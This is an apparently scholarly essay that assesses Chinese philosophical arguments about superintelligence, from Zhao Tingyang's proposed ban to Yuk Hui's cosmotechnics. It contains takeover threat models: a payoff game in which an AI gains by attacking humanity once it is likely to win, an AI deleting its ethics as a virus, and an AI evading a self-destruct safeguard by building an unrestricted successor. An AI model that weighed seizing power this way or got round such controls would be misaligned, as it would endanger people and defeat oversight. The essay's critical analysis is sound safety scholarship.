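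The division of labour already looks doubtful, since AI learned to write passable poems before it could reliably tidy a house. Xia also says that a superintelligence mustn't control the production of every resource or become more general than humans. These limits might well make us safer, but they rule out most of what people usually mean by superintelligence. The first principle also depends on somebody making the machine prefer deserts. Xia has already said that people can't simply implant values in such a machine or shape them through feedback alone, so the principle requires much of the alignment it was supposed to replace.

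The second principle, mutual recognition, addresses the conflicts people also have over religion, politics and respect. Xia draws on the philosopher Axel Honneth for this, and on Charles Taylor for the idea that a just society recognises differences between groups instead of ignoring them. Humans and machines should value each other for their own sake, which Xia thinks requires a shared world and machines capable of empathy. For instance, two people can recognise each other's poetry only if both think poems are worth writing.

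This goes further than a bargain, because a machine that valued humans for their own sake would keep doing so after it stopped needing their electricity. It could supply the motive missing from Xiang and Shen's account. But Xia doesn't explain how to build such a machine, and recognition needs limits, since we can't be expected to respect values that include getting rid of us. Xia declines to choose between alignment and symbiosis, because they suit different kinds of AI, and ends by offering a choice between stopping innovation completely and continuing while adjusting to the risks, though governments could also delay the most dangerous projects and allow the rest.

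Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun (2023), philosophers at Xiamen University, are more willing to press ahead. *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* argues, oddly, that superintelligence is possible but AGI isn't. They imagine a plague that kills humans but spares dogs, so surgeons transplant human brains into dogs' bodies. Our usual ways of telling humans from dogs would then fail, and Wang and Ma infer that there is no necessary line between human intelligence and AGI either. But the lack of a sharp line doesn't make AGI impossible, just as men can have thinning hair even though we can't say exactly how many hairs make a man bald.

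They then describe a society with only one kind of high intelligence, where each newcomer destroys and replaces the last, and one side's gain is the other's loss. They contrast this with a society of several kinds, where everyone can gain. They list nine possible members, including enhanced humans, cyborgs, robots, intelligent swarms, beings that exist only in virtual worlds, and an intelligent planet. They advise people to give up the idea that AI can only obey humans, and to work towards a society with several kinds of high intelligence.

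Wang Xiaoyang and Ma support this with ideas from evolutionary theory and game theory, but they don't set out a game. A simple one shows the gap in their argument. Suppose cooperation gives an AI and humanity 3 each. If the AI attacks to seize everything and succeeds, it gets 5 and humanity gets nothing. If the attack fails, the AI gets nothing. Cooperation produces the larger total, 6 rather than 5. But if *p* is the AI's chance of success, attacking gives it 5*p* on average, which is more than 3 whenever *p* is above 0.6. As the AI becomes more powerful, cooperation becomes less attractive to it compared with attacking, even though the total gain from cooperation hasn't changed. Other AIs could reduce this danger by opposing an attack or increase it by joining one.

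Their argument about moral status has a similar gap. They borrow the philosopher John Searle's idea that people create some facts by declaring them, as when a government makes a piece of paper count as money. They argue that humans gave themselves moral standing this way and that a self-aware AI could do the same. But money works because other people accept it. An AI's claim to moral standing would also need human acceptance, and humans might eventually need AIs to accept their claim too.

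Besides declarations and games, they also want legislation, independent ethics committees and machines with a compassionate disposition. Their idiom for compassion, *beitian minren*, literally means grieving over heaven and pitying people, and is about as close as the article comes to the classical idea of heaven.

A case for symbiosis doesn't need the unity of heaven and humanity, since Xia makes one without it, as do Wang Xiaoyang and Ma. Like Xiang and Shen, though, they don't show how to make a much stronger partner care about a weaker one.

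### The Way as a limit on technique

Wang Qian and Zhang Wei (2026), the Dalian philosophers who ask which possible technologies people ought to build, use the classics more practically. *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development from the Perspective of Science Culture* relies on two principles they find in traditional Chinese thinking about technology: letting the Way govern technique (*yi dao yu shu*) and following nature.

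Xiang and Shen distinguish a small Way from a great one. The small Way concerns only the worker, the tool and the material, as when Cook Ding guides his blade through the gaps in the joints. The great Way also includes society, the environment, morality and the health of body and mind. To illustrate, they imagine a "smart knife" that can see through an ox and cut it up better than the cook. The knife would satisfy the small Way, but it would be expensive to make and repair, farmers would have to send their animals to a central plant, and the cook would lose work that is good for him. They also describe a farmer whose only remaining job is to press a switch, and ask whether he would need to join a gym.

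The cost argument is the weakest part of this, because smart knives might become cheap. A butcher with a bad back might also be glad of one. But Wang Qian and Zhang Wei are right that comparing two cuts of beef leaves out most of what would change.

Their best example of what a machine can't replace comes from the American philosopher Carl Mitcham. A child learning calligraphy with a brush seems to hold the hands of earlier generations. Mitcham asks whose hand the child would be holding if an AI brush wrote beautiful characters by itself.

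Xiang and Shen also draw some early warning signs from the Way. They are suspicious of a product that earns a company a lot of money without making users feel safer or better served, especially if the company keeps asking users for personal information and liability waivers. A regulator could check for these signs before anyone is seriously harmed.

They use "following nature" to mean respecting natural laws and people's inborn character, including their senses, feelings and ability to deal with one another. They worry about children whose eyesight suffers from hours in front of screens, and about care robots that give families an excuse not to visit. This definition is narrower than the old idea of *ziran* (naturalness) but easier to apply, because a doctor can measure a child's eyesight.

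Most of these limits pass the removal test. A parent can worry about a child's eyes without Daoism, and a good impact assessment would consider everything that belongs to the great Way. But the Way shifts the burden of proof. An ordinary assessment may approve the smart knife if its benefits outweigh its harms, whereas Wang Qian and Zhang Wei start from work that already goes well and ask why anyone would replace it.

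They also rely on *xin*, the heart-mind, which in Chinese thought both thinks and feels. They think it can sense that a technology is harming people before the harm is easy to measure. Wang Chen and Ren Xiangshi (2025) also start from *xin* in *Building a Human–Machine Relationship with the Heart-Mind as Its Origin*. They trace social and environmental strain to an unsettled human mind, and want designers to aim for a calm mind as well as knowledge and physical comfort. The guidance in both articles therefore comes from within people, rather than from the larger unity that Xiang and Shen look to.

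Wang Qian and Zhang Wei dismiss the fear that AI might rule over humans, which they say comes from "deifying" it. In their view, AI imitates the slow, logical thinking of the left half of the brain, while intuition and creativity come from elsewhere in the brain and are in principle beyond AI. This is a poor account of modern AI, whose learned pattern-matching looks more like quick intuition than step-by-step logic. The division between a logical left brain and a creative right brain is also a crude simplification. And a machine wouldn't need every human ability to overpower us.

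Xiang and Shen give a better reason to worry in their own article, where they warn that people who surround themselves with automation may lose the ability to change course when it starts to damage society or the environment. That could happen even if AI remained only a tool.

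## Zhao Tingyang and Yuk Hui: why a harmonious cosmology does not settle the question

Wang Qian and Zhang Wei thought AI could never rule over people. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who took part in the Beijing dialogues, thinks it could, and wants people not to build one kind of AI. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* introduced him to English readers by comparing him with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Yuk Hui, who studied computer engineering in Hong Kong before he turned to philosophy, accepts that Chinese thought joins heaven and humans, but his account of technology suggests that nobody can add this harmony to a machine already built on other assumptions.

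### An upgrade of existence

In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, Zhao (2019) distinguishes two kinds of improvement. A technical upgrade makes something better at what it already does, while an existential upgrade turns it into a higher kind of being. Many fish and viruses have evolved almost to perfection without an existential upgrade. AlphaGo Zero can beat anyone at the board game Go, but Zhao sees it only as an interesting robot. Every useful machine surpasses people at something, which is why people build it. Zhao therefore argues that the danger of AI will come from self-consciousness, not from capacity.

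A self-conscious AI could examine the rules it runs on and write new ones. If it also invented a general language as rich as human language, it could redefine every program in that language, including any limits people had set. *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhou's review of Zhao's 2022 book, reports that Zhao calls this a problem of "de-existence", because one being's existence would put another's at risk.

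The "myth" in the book's title is the story in which such an AI appears and displaces humans as the subjects who make decisions, and the "elegy" is the lament for what then happens to humanity. As Zhou explains it, the myth contains the elegy, so people who celebrate the arrival of superintelligence are also describing their own loss.

Zhao thinks people would suffer this loss even under a kind superintelligence. It might protect them and meet all their needs, but they would have created their own overlord. He contrasts this with the biblical creation story, in which God could safely give humans free will because he remained infinitely stronger than they were. People who created a superintelligence with free will would be weaker than it.

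Zhao traces the wish to build one to European history. Medieval scholars studied the world to understand God and ended up putting humans at the centre of knowledge. Philosophers such as Descartes and Kant then made the human being an independent subject, who could eventually claim the right to decide what to become. Zhao sees gene editing and AI as the logical end of this "self-defined human". His argument has some tension, since he blames modern people for acting like gods but also mourns the loss of their "existential sovereignty". He could reply that people can want to run their own lives without wanting to be gods.

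### Can a machine reflect on itself?

Zhao doesn't expect computers to become self-aware just by getting faster. An ordinary computer is a Turing machine, a device that follows preset rules, and he thinks it can't reflect on those rules. He compares it to a system of mathematics before the logician Kurt Gödel found a way to make such a system refer to itself. By analogy, scientists would have to implant self-reflection in a computer to make it a "super-Turing machine".

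Zhao's comparison with Gödel undermines his argument. Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, so that ordinary arithmetic could express claims about its own formulas. He then constructed a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". Arithmetic therefore already has the means of self-reference, though a consistent system cannot prove that particular statement. Programs can also read and change their own code, and they needn't be self-aware to do so. A machine could therefore rewrite its own rules, which is the ability Zhao fears, without having any inner life.

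He also claims too much when he says that humans can control any machine that lacks self-awareness. Computer worms, which nobody thinks are self-aware, have spread far beyond their creators' control.

One of his examples is also out of date. He expected a computer asked for the last digit of pi to go on calculating forever, but a chatbot now answers that there isn't one. *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind* (Zhao, 2027), the English edition of his essays, separates the essays from before ChatGPT and those of "the ChatGPT era" in its contents list, so the early examples may not reflect his later views.

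Two other Chinese articles bear on the idea of an existential upgrade. Yang (2025), in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, compares the development of AI to a rock with cracks that haven't yet split it, and denies that narrow AI leads smoothly to superintelligence. This supports Zhao's view that a superintelligence would be more than a better tool. Wang and Ma, who expect humans and AI to live in harmony, argue from functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. If they are right, developers who improve a system's functioning might give it self-awareness without intending to, which would make Zhao's ban harder to enforce.

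### Why Zhao would stop

Zhao rejects the hope, which Zeng shares, of making AI safe by giving it human morality. People's values conflict, so an AI that learned one set might despise people who held another. In Zhao's view, a superintelligence would also put its own interests first, and would treat an ethical code that served only humans as a virus and delete it.

This last point assumes that the AI's real interests are separate from the values it has learned. If it cared about people, it would have no reason to delete that concern, just as most parents would refuse a pill that stopped them loving their children. But developers would still have to know whether the AI cared or had only learned to act as if it did.

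Zhao hopes that if a superintelligence appears, it will have no desires, emotions or values. He likens it to the Buddha-nature and quotes a line from chapter 2 of the *Zhuangzi*, "I have lost myself". The man who says this is leaning on his armrest, with a body like withered wood and a mind like dead ashes, and he is harmless mainly because he isn't doing anything. A machine that runs a power grid has to treat some outcomes as better than others, and a truly indifferent one would have no reason to keep hospitals supplied with power.

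Zhao also sets out safety conditions. Humans and AI would need almost unlimited energy, so that they didn't compete for it. The AI would need a self-destruct program that went off if the AI tried to change its own code or remove the program. Zhao calls this a "Gödelian" detonator but admits that it is a philosophical fancy. Gödel's theorem is about statements that a system can't prove, and it doesn't show how to write code that nobody can remove. An AI could also leave its own code alone and build a second AI without a detonator.

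Zhao himself adds that an AI might crack the device, or might destroy itself after people have come to depend on it for survival. He concludes that the only sure protection is to prohibit any all-powerful AI capable of self-reflection.

Somebody would have to enforce this prohibition everywhere. Zhao proposes a world political system based on the old idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", which leaves no country outside. Its members would put reducing harm to one another before increasing their own gains. They would also follow what he calls "Confucian improvement", under which a change counts as progress only if everyone benefits. The economists' usual standard, Pareto improvement, requires only that somebody gains and nobody loses. A drug that let a thousand billionaires live to 200 would therefore fail Zhao's test, even though it might count as a Pareto improvement. This matters to him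 because he thinks wars over longer life and greater intelligence could destroy humanity before any AI does.

But an authority strong enough to close every secret laboratory could also abuse its power. Zhao fears a ruling class that keeps advanced technology for itself, and he would need to explain why the officials of a tianxia system wouldn't become such a class. A treaty with inspectors would be a more modest way to enforce the same ban.

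### What Zhao takes from Chinese philosophy

Zhou thinks the interplay of myth and elegy shows the value of Chinese philosophy. The most important Chinese idea in Zhao's argument is *shengsheng*, roughly "life giving rise to life", from the *Book of Changes*. He connects it with *zuo*, "to make". Ancient books credit early people with making nets, ploughs, boats, markets and writing, and Zhao holds that they did so to secure a future in which humans could flourish. He infers that people must never make something that could end human life. The historical claim is too simple, because the old lists of inventions also include weapons, which secure a future for some people by taking it from others.

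Song also drew on the *Book of Changes*, but took from it the reassuring thought that every situation has a way out. Zhao finds a prohibition in the same book, so a reader can't tell from the book alone whether to stay calm about AI or stop building it.

Under the removal test, most of Zhao's case stands without shengsheng, and he himself appeals to ordinary risk aversion. Shengsheng adds an absolute limit. In a world of eight billion people, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths. Someone who only counted lives might accept that risk for an AI likely to save twenty million people from disease. Zhao would refuse, because he doesn't allow anyone to risk the whole species. Other ethical theories could supply a similar limit, but his argument relies on shengsheng for it.

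His other classical example supports him less well. In the novel *Journey to the West*, the gods can't control the Monkey King. Zhao says they still considered him dangerous after his imprisonment under a mountain, and that he stopped being a threat only when he became a Buddha. He concludes that creating our own Monkey King would be reckless. But in the novel the monkey also wears a headband that tightens when his master recites a spell, and he spends years protecting this much weaker master. The story therefore supports restraint followed by moral training at least as well as it supports Zhao's conclusion. AI developers also have no equivalent of the Buddha, who caught the monkey for the gods.

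### Yuk Hui and cosmotechnics

Hui (2016), in *The Question Concerning Technology in China*, starts from two claims that seem to conflict. One is that technology is universal, because people everywhere use it to extend their bodies and store their memories. The other is that technology differs between cultures, because people always make things within a particular understanding of the cosmos. The anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan explained the differences as local variations on a universal tendency. On his account, the wheel belongs to that tendency, and whether it has spokes depends on circumstances.

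Hui thinks the differences go deeper. He defines cosmotechnics as "the unification between the cosmic order and the moral order through technical activities". On this view, a technology always comes with a view of what the world is like and how people should live in it. His example is Chinese medicine, which describes the body in the same terms as the cosmos, such as yin and yang. In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (2017), he adds that there are many cosmotechnics, not one or two.

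Hui finds the same variety in myths about where technology came from. In the Greek story, Prometheus steals fire for humans, and Zeus has him chained to a cliff. In the Chinese stories, Nüwa makes people from clay and mends the broken sky, Fuxi invents the eight trigrams, and Shennong risks poisoning himself to learn which plants are safe to eat. None of them rebels against heaven. Hui objects to treating Prometheus as a hero for all humanity because it presents one culture's view of technology as universal.

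Hui understands the Chinese view through the pairing of dao, the Way, with *qi*, a tool or vessel (a different character from the qi that means vital energy). His best illustration is the ritual vessel, to which the *Book of Rites* devotes a long chapter. A bronze cup can hold wine anywhere, but in a ceremony its proper use also helps people maintain their moral relations. Chinese thinkers variously said that tools illuminate the Way, carry it or serve it.

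In Hui's account, this pairing broke down after Britain defeated China in the Opium Wars. Reformers wanted to import Western machines only as instruments and leave Chinese thought as it was. But a railway or a factory changes when people get up, where they live and whom they work for, and Hui concludes that the reformers failed to keep thought and machines apart.

The pairing of Way and tool rests on the continuity between heaven and humans. Hui explains this continuity through *ganying*, "feeling and response", which he calls resonance. Humans and heaven belong to one connected whole, so people can sense heaven's order and feel a moral obligation to follow it. In an interview, *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, he describes dao as a movement that keeps opposites continuous, such as heaven and human or Way and tool. He says the Greeks saw contradictions in such pairs.

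Hui also says that someone who fails to follow the resonance acts against nature, so a machine that belonged to the whole might fail to follow it too.

### The singularity and "Daoist robots"

The singularity is the point at which AI or technologically enhanced minds surpass human intelligence. In the interview, Hui opposes the idea that the whole world should converge on it, a view he associates with the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. He wants technology to branch in several directions. Others jokingly call what he has in mind "Daoist robots". He says the phrase sounds "really exotic", but takes it as an invitation to think about how non-European thought could change the course of technology.

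Interviewing Hui, Nathan Gardels remarks that Chinese cosmotechnics so far seems to mean gene-edited babies and a surveillance state. Hui answers that better 5G networks or a better algorithm for China's social credit system would still belong to today's "mono-technological culture". Chinese engineers can therefore build technology that isn't based on Chinese thought.

If Hui is right, describing a technology in Daoist terms cannot make it harmonious. Suppose a company trains an AI to keep people on its app for as long as possible, names it Ziran and announces that it is one with the ten thousand things. The developers have still rewarded it for holding people's attention, and it still treats its users as a resource. If the developers wanted to build it on other assumptions, they would have to change what they measure and count as success. This is a problem for Song and Gai, who imagine a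 superintelligence much like the one the industry hopes to build and then find a place for it in a Chinese cosmos.

A resemblance to Chinese thought doesn't settle the question either. Gardels suggests that Western thought is becoming Daoist, because machines that learn through feedback adapt to their surroundings as living things do. Hui agrees that such machines overcome the old opposition between mechanism and organism, but he explains that Heidegger saw cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, as the fulfilment of Western philosophy. So a machine that behaves like an organism can still serve the project of controlling nature.

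Hui's claim is more convincing for the goals of a technology than for its parts. A computer chip multiplies two numbers the same way whatever its designer believes about heaven, but what developers reward an AI for depends on their values.

Hui also doesn't explain how to build an alternative. He says it might mean new ways of knowing rather than more advanced technologies. An AI developer who agreed with him completely would still not know what to do differently. And a technology that did grow out of Chinese cosmology might not be safe. External alchemy fits Hui's definition very closely, and its elixirs were poisonous.

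### Is there one Chinese cosmology?

Pavanini, in *Cosmotechnics from an anthropotechnological perspective*, points to a possible tension in Hui's project, which treats technology as common to all humans but also stresses how differently each culture practises and understands it. The more Hui emphasises what is common, the less there is for cosmology to explain. If he emphasises only the differences, it becomes hard to say why these practices all count as technology.

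Carl Mitcham admires the book but has other reservations. In *Varieties of Technological Experience*, his review in Issues in Science and Technology, he expects most readers to find the book's long engagement with Heidegger strained, and he calls reading Hui a stimulating start that "is not enough". He also describes meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in 2017 where the French scholar Bruno Latour asked Chinese colleagues for Chinese perspectives on the ecological crisis. Latour often got silence or talk at cross purposes, and the Chinese scholars were more interested in his own theory. A few meetings don't prove much, but they suggest that not every Chinese scholar has a Chinese cosmology ready to offer.

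The classical texts also make it hard to speak of a single cosmology. Xunzi separated heaven's work from human work, and the *Guoyu* praised a ruler for cutting the communication between heaven and earth. Hui's contrast between a relational China and a West concerned with substance leaves little room for either. He admits that he risks oversimplifying and that such generalizations have exceptions, but Xunzi and the *Guoyu* are major exceptions.

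Hui has a partial reply, because he doesn't want to restore a pure Chinese tradition. He writes that reviving the old metaphysics would be insufficient, and that technology has always passed between peoples. *On the Persistence of the Non-modern* also criticises attempts to uncover national or regional "alternative modernities". He could therefore treat dao and qi as materials for something new, whether or not everyone in ancient China agreed about them. That makes his project easier to defend, but its success would then depend on what people built rather than on how old the ideas were.

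### Chinese thinkers who welcomed machines

The collection *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, edited by Anna Greenspan, Bogna Konior, Benjamin Bratton and Amy Ireland, gives a more varied history. The opening of its introduction, which Urbanomic published as *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, asks whether a machine belongs among the ten thousand things or breaks the continuity of heaven, earth and humans. It finds that early Chinese attitudes to technology varied widely, so Zhuangzi's gardener, who fears a machine heart, represents only one of them.

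The excerpt from the introduction in Big Think collects views that are friendlier to technology. The Mohists sided with artisans against the Confucian ideal of transmitting old things instead of creating new ones. In the eleventh century, the Confucian Shen Kuo, who recorded discoveries in mathematics, physics and medicine, saw no contradiction between technology and the teachings of Confucius. Buddhists were among the first to adopt printing, and some now use smartphone rituals and robot monks. The late Qing reformer Tan Sitong found Confucian philosophy expressed in electromagnetic communication.

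The introduction also shows that suspicion of machines isn't especially Chinese. One German critic of early photography thought that even wanting to capture fleeting images was blasphemous.

Modern Chinese culture offers further evidence of enthusiasm. Urbanomic's *China AI* (2023), a set of extracts, includes one from an essay by Shuang Frost on the language of AI and "black tech", a term linked to the Japanese series *Full Metal Panic!*. In the series, secret inventions become commonplace among people who don't know where they came from. Another extract describes artificiality as feeling more desirable than the real. But a term linked to Japanese popular fiction and a taste for the artificial aren't evidence of an ancient cosmology's influence.

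This history is good evidence against the claim that Chinese thought as a whole distrusts machines, and it weakens Hui's broad contrast between China and the West. It is less relevant to superintelligence, because printing presses and telegraphs don't pursue aims of their own. The introduction also mentions the Buddhist idea that even non-sentient beings have Buddha-nature. That could include an AI, but it could also include something as destructive as a landslide, so it doesn't show that an AI would be safe to live with.

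Even the Mohists didn't welcome every clever device. According to the *Mozi*, the craftsman Gongshu Ban made a wooden magpie that flew for three days without landing. Mozi told him it was worth less than a linchpin, which a carpenter can quickly cut from three inches of wood and which lets a cart carry a heavy load. He said that work is skilful if it benefits people and clumsy if it doesn't. Mozi could apply that standard to the magpie without asking whether it was one with heaven.

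## Do the classical texts reach agents more capable than humans?

Most of the modern proposals don't need their classical premises. The table gives each proposal's main classical source, its conclusion about AI, and the result of the removal test. None of the proposals includes this test.

| Author | Classical source | Conclusion about AI | Result of the removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Song | The triad of heaven, earth and humans | A more capable AI is no demotion and no cause for panic | The point about demotion fails; the point about panic doesn't follow even with the source |
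| Chenyang Li | Mencius on graded care | AI can have some moral standing, below that of humans | The grades fail; the safety rules stand |
| Gai Fei | Daoist immortals | Superintelligence may be a new kind of celestial | Fails |
| Robin Wang | Union with dao | AI should bring people closer to themselves, others and nature | Stands, but the aims can conflict |
| D'Ambrosio | Laozi and Zhuangzi on the limits of knowledge | People should expect less prediction and control from AI | Stands |
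| Zeng Yi | Wang Yangming; the true person | Developers should build AI that cares, and keep overseeing it | Stands |
| Xiang and Shen | A revised unity of heaven and humanity | Humans and machines can evolve together, with humans first | Stands |
| Wang Qian and Zhang Wei | The Way governs technique | Developers should build only what they ought to build | Mostly stands, but the burden of proof shifts |
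| Zhao Tingyang | "Life giving rise to life" | Nobody should build an all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself | Mostly stands, but not as an absolute limit |
| Yuk Hui | The pairing of Way and tool | Technology should branch in several directions | The call for variety stands; the Chinese branch fails |

The classical texts matter most on questions of rank, meaning or the burden of proof. They don't show how a superintelligence would treat people. D'Ambrosio thinks it is "wrong-headed" to expect definite answers from the classics on issues they don't discuss.

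The classical texts do describe meetings with greater beings. Chapter 17 of the *Zhuangzi*, *The Floods of Autumn* (James Legge's translation, Chinese Text Project), opens with the earl of the Yellow River in flood season. His river is so wide that nobody can tell an ox from a horse on the far bank, and he thinks all the beauty in the world is his. Then he reaches the sea and can't find the end of it. Ruo, the lord of the sea, compares himself to a small stone on a great mountain and tells the earl that humans, next to everything else, are less than one hair on a horse's body.

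This passage supports Song's argument about status better than the triad does, because it gives humans no special place and even the sea has a modest view of itself. But the sea wants nothing from the river, so the earl loses his pride but none of his water.

We can't be sure that Zhuangzi wrote any of this. Chapters 17 and 18 come from the "outer" part of the book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls even his authorship of the first seven, "inner" chapters a speculative hypothesis.

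### Heaven's work or humanity's

Late in their conversation, the earl asks what belongs to heaven and what belongs to humans. Ruo answers that the four feet of oxen and horses belong to heaven, while haltering the horse's head and piercing the ox's nose belong to humans. He warns against letting the human destroy the heavenly.

By this standard, AI is a human product, because people make it for their own purposes, just as they make halters. This is consistent with Song's argument for sometimes suppressing AI, but not with her view of AI as one more member of the natural order.

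The alternative is to treat everything that happens as natural. Guo Xiang, whose commentary shaped how later readers understood the *Zhuangzi*, came close to this view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Guo Xiang (c. 252—312 C.E.)* quotes his view that things "arise of themselves, and are not caused by something else". He argued that people can't live without oxen and horses, and that since the animals don't refuse the rope and the halter, wearing them is part of what heaven has allotted them. But an ox with a rope through its nose can't easily refuse, which weakens his argument.

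On Guo's view AI would be natural too, and Zeng's principles also suggest this by describing AI as an extension of evolution. But human extinction would then be just as natural. Chinese Text Project's *Perfect Enjoyment*, chapter 18 of the *Zhuangzi*, ends with a chain of transformations from water plants through insects and a panther to a horse and then a human being, who goes back into the *ji* from which all things come. Legge translates *ji* as "Machinery", and the gardener used the same word when speaking of machine hearts. Here it probably means the hidden source of change rather than a device, but the passage could easily be used to support the view that AI is humanity's natural successor.

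Earlier in the same chapter, Zhuangzi drums on a basin and sings after his wife's death, because he has come to see her birth and death as like the change of seasons. But she had raised children and died old, so his calm is no guide to how we should feel about a machine killing everybody's children.

The river earl asks what he should do and what he should avoid if nothing is noble or mean from the standpoint of dao. Ruo tells him only to let things transform by themselves. This answer would not help a regulator decide whether to license a new AI system.

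A defender can reply that the earl goes on to ask what is so valuable about dao, and Ruo answers that people who understand it know how to act as circumstances change and don't let things harm them. He says fire can't burn them because they can tell safety from danger and are careful about what they approach. This is sensible advice about AI, and it counts against citing Zhuangzi to justify accepting whatever the industry builds. But the caution comes from not wanting to get hurt, and people can want that without deciding what belongs to heaven.

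Guo also has an answer. Lynn, in *The Multifaceted Advice of the Zhuangzi*, explains that for Guo, civilization corrupted people and cost them their naturalness, which they can recover by becoming sages. If people can lose their naturalness, then not everything they do is natural, and naturalness can guide them after all. Guo thought that each creature has an allotted capacity, and that people may halter a horse but destroy what heaven gave it if they drive it beyond that capacity.

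This works for a horse, whose legs don't depend on what its owner wants. Guo wasn't writing about machines, and it is hard to see what would count as driving an AI too far on his terms, because developers set its capacities and change them with every version. The distinction between heaven and humans is more useful for judging what AI does to people, because people existed before AI and have eyes, families and tempers that no company designed.

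### Straw dogs

In most of the classical accounts, humans become one with heaven by adjusting to it. Even Xunzi, who separated heaven's work from that of humans, said people should plan around heaven's seasons. If a superintelligence took heaven's place as the greater power, then under these accounts people should adjust to it, but nothing in them would require it to look after people.

Chapter 5 of the *Daodejing* is the hardest text for anyone who hopes otherwise. It opens with the claim that heaven and earth are not humane and treat the ten thousand things as straw dogs. The sage is not humane either and treats the people the same way. In a note to his translation at Sacred Texts, Legge explains that people used these dogs when praying for rain and threw them aside after the sacrifice. He thought the comparison "does not seem a happy one".

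Wang Bi read the line more mildly, taking the straw and the dogs separately. The earth doesn't grow straw for animals, but animals eat it, and nothing produces dogs for people, but people eat them. Heaven and earth leave things alone, and things manage among themselves. He thought kindness would spoil this, because whoever is kind starts to arrange and change things, which then lose their true nature. In D'Ambrosio's similar reading, the sage forgets about humaneness as an abstract ideal and doesn't act for its sake.

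Wang Bi's heaven is impartial rather than cruel, and people can live under it because it has no goals. Rain can ruin a harvest, but not on purpose, and it leaves plenty of places dry. Wang Bi never had to consider an indifferent power that had goals. A superintelligence that was equally indifferent to people but wanted land for power stations might leave them nowhere to farm.

In some texts, however, heaven follows people. In his defence of the unity of heaven and humanity, Yu Yingshi cites a phrase from the *Book of Documents* that Fan He translates as "the intelligence of heaven is in line with the intelligence of people". On this view, heaven judges a ruler as his people do. Dong Zhongshu's heaven also responds to human conduct, through floods and omens. A superintelligence that took its judgements from people would be much safer than one that treated them as straw dogs. But both texts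 assume a heaven that cares how people live, and a superintelligence might not.

Chapter 4 of the *Zhuangzi* has more practical advice on living beside a dangerous power. Yan He is about to become tutor to the heir of Wey, a born killer. If he lets the prince run wild, the state will suffer, and if he imposes rules, the prince may kill him. His adviser Qu Boyu tells him to go along with the prince, being childish when the prince is childish, and to get through to him without hurting him. Qu Boyu warns him not to act like the mantis that raises its arms to stop a carriage, and tells him to learn from the tiger keeper, who never gives his tiger a live animal, or even a whole one, because killing and tearing would enrage it. The keeper also tracks when the tiger is hungry, and it fawns on him.

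*Birds and Beasts in the Zhuangzi* translates Guo's comment on the story. He says that following principle creates love even between different kinds of creature, while going against it makes close friends take up arms.

This is probably the closest the classics come to advice on living with a stronger being, but it wouldn't help much with a superintelligence. The keeper is cleverer than the tiger and controls its food. A superintelligence would know more about our appetites than we knew about its aims, so we would be in the tiger's position rather than the keeper's. Qu's advice is also for someone who already has a tiger, whereas people can still decide whether to build a superintelligence.

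### Who should practise wuwei

Laozi gives much of his advice on *wuwei* (non-coercive action) to rulers, so it matters most for whoever has the most power to interfere. A superintelligence would have more of that power than people, so anyone who recommends wuwei to humans as a way of living with it may be advising the wrong party. D'Ambrosio leaves open what reading the *Daodejing* as advice for rulers would mean for AI.

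A superintelligence that practised wuwei could be very good to live with. Chapter 10 of the Daodejing describes a virtue that produces without possessing and develops things without controlling them. A system with this virtue might stop a pandemic and then leave people to run their own lives.

The *Zhuangzi* says in chapter 18 that heaven and earth do nothing and yet leave nothing undone, but it expresses some doubt that people can act this way, asking what human being could manage it. A machine might not manage it either, even if it lacked human vanity and greed. What it wanted would depend on its training, and a machine that wanted more computing power could be as grasping as a human ruler.

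Chapter 3 of the *Daodejing* describes a less attractive kind of wuwei. The sage governs by emptying people's minds and filling their bellies, weakening their wills and strengthening their bones. He always keeps them without knowledge or desire, which Wang Bi explained as keeping them genuine. A superintelligence that followed this chapter literally would keep humans healthy, well fed and ignorant, which is close to the benevolent overlord that Zhao fears.

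Laozi's warning about prohibitions also gives a king selfish reasons for restraint, since he needs people who can pay taxes and fight. A superintelligence with its own robots and power supply wouldn't need humans. Sharing an origin with them wouldn't give it a reason for restraint either, since that doesn't make the two benefit each other.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a report from Fudan University, also address the imbalance of power, but they propose a contract between humans and machines. They explain that states have traditionally formed alliances out of necessity, and that a state may withdraw once it becomes strong enough. They call this a "negative" contract and want a "positive" one, under which humans and AI no longer face each other in a state of nature and humans keep the final decision. They state the problem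 clearly, but the stronger party could still leave a positive contract unless it wanted to stay or something could hold it there.

The best classical reply is in chapter 61 of the *Daodejing*, which is about large and small states. If a large state places itself below a small one, it wins the small state over, and if a small state places itself below a large one, the large state accepts it. Laozi advises both sides, which makes the chapter a better model for unequal partners than advice addressed only to kings, though he adds that the larger side should take the lower place. However, the small state's reward is to join the large one and serve it, and many people would want more than that from life with a superintelligence.

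### The seabird

A superintelligence that cared about people and avoided forcing them could still misjudge them, as the marquis of Lu misjudged the seabird he killed by treating it to a banquet. Confucius tells this story in chapter 18 of the *Zhuangzi* because he is worried about his disciple Yan Hui, who has left for the state of Qi. He fears that Hui will lecture its ruler about the sage-kings, and that the ruler will look for their qualities in himself, fail to find them, become suspicious and have Hui killed. Hui's lecture corresponds to the banquet, and the ruler, though powerful, corresponds to the bird.

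The story can therefore apply to AI in two ways, though both go beyond the text. If the superintelligence is the marquis, it may give people what it would like in their place. If it is the bird, developers may be giving human morality to a mind that it doesn't suit, and the developers may fare worse than the bird did. This second reading supports Gai's and Zhao's doubts about giving human values to AI.

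Confucius says that people should care for a bird in a way that suits it, letting it perch in deep forests, float on rivers and lakes, eat eels and small fish, and fly with its own flock. Music that draws a crowd makes birds fly away and fish dive. Because fish live in water that would drown people, the ancient sages didn't expect the same abilities or the same work from everyone.

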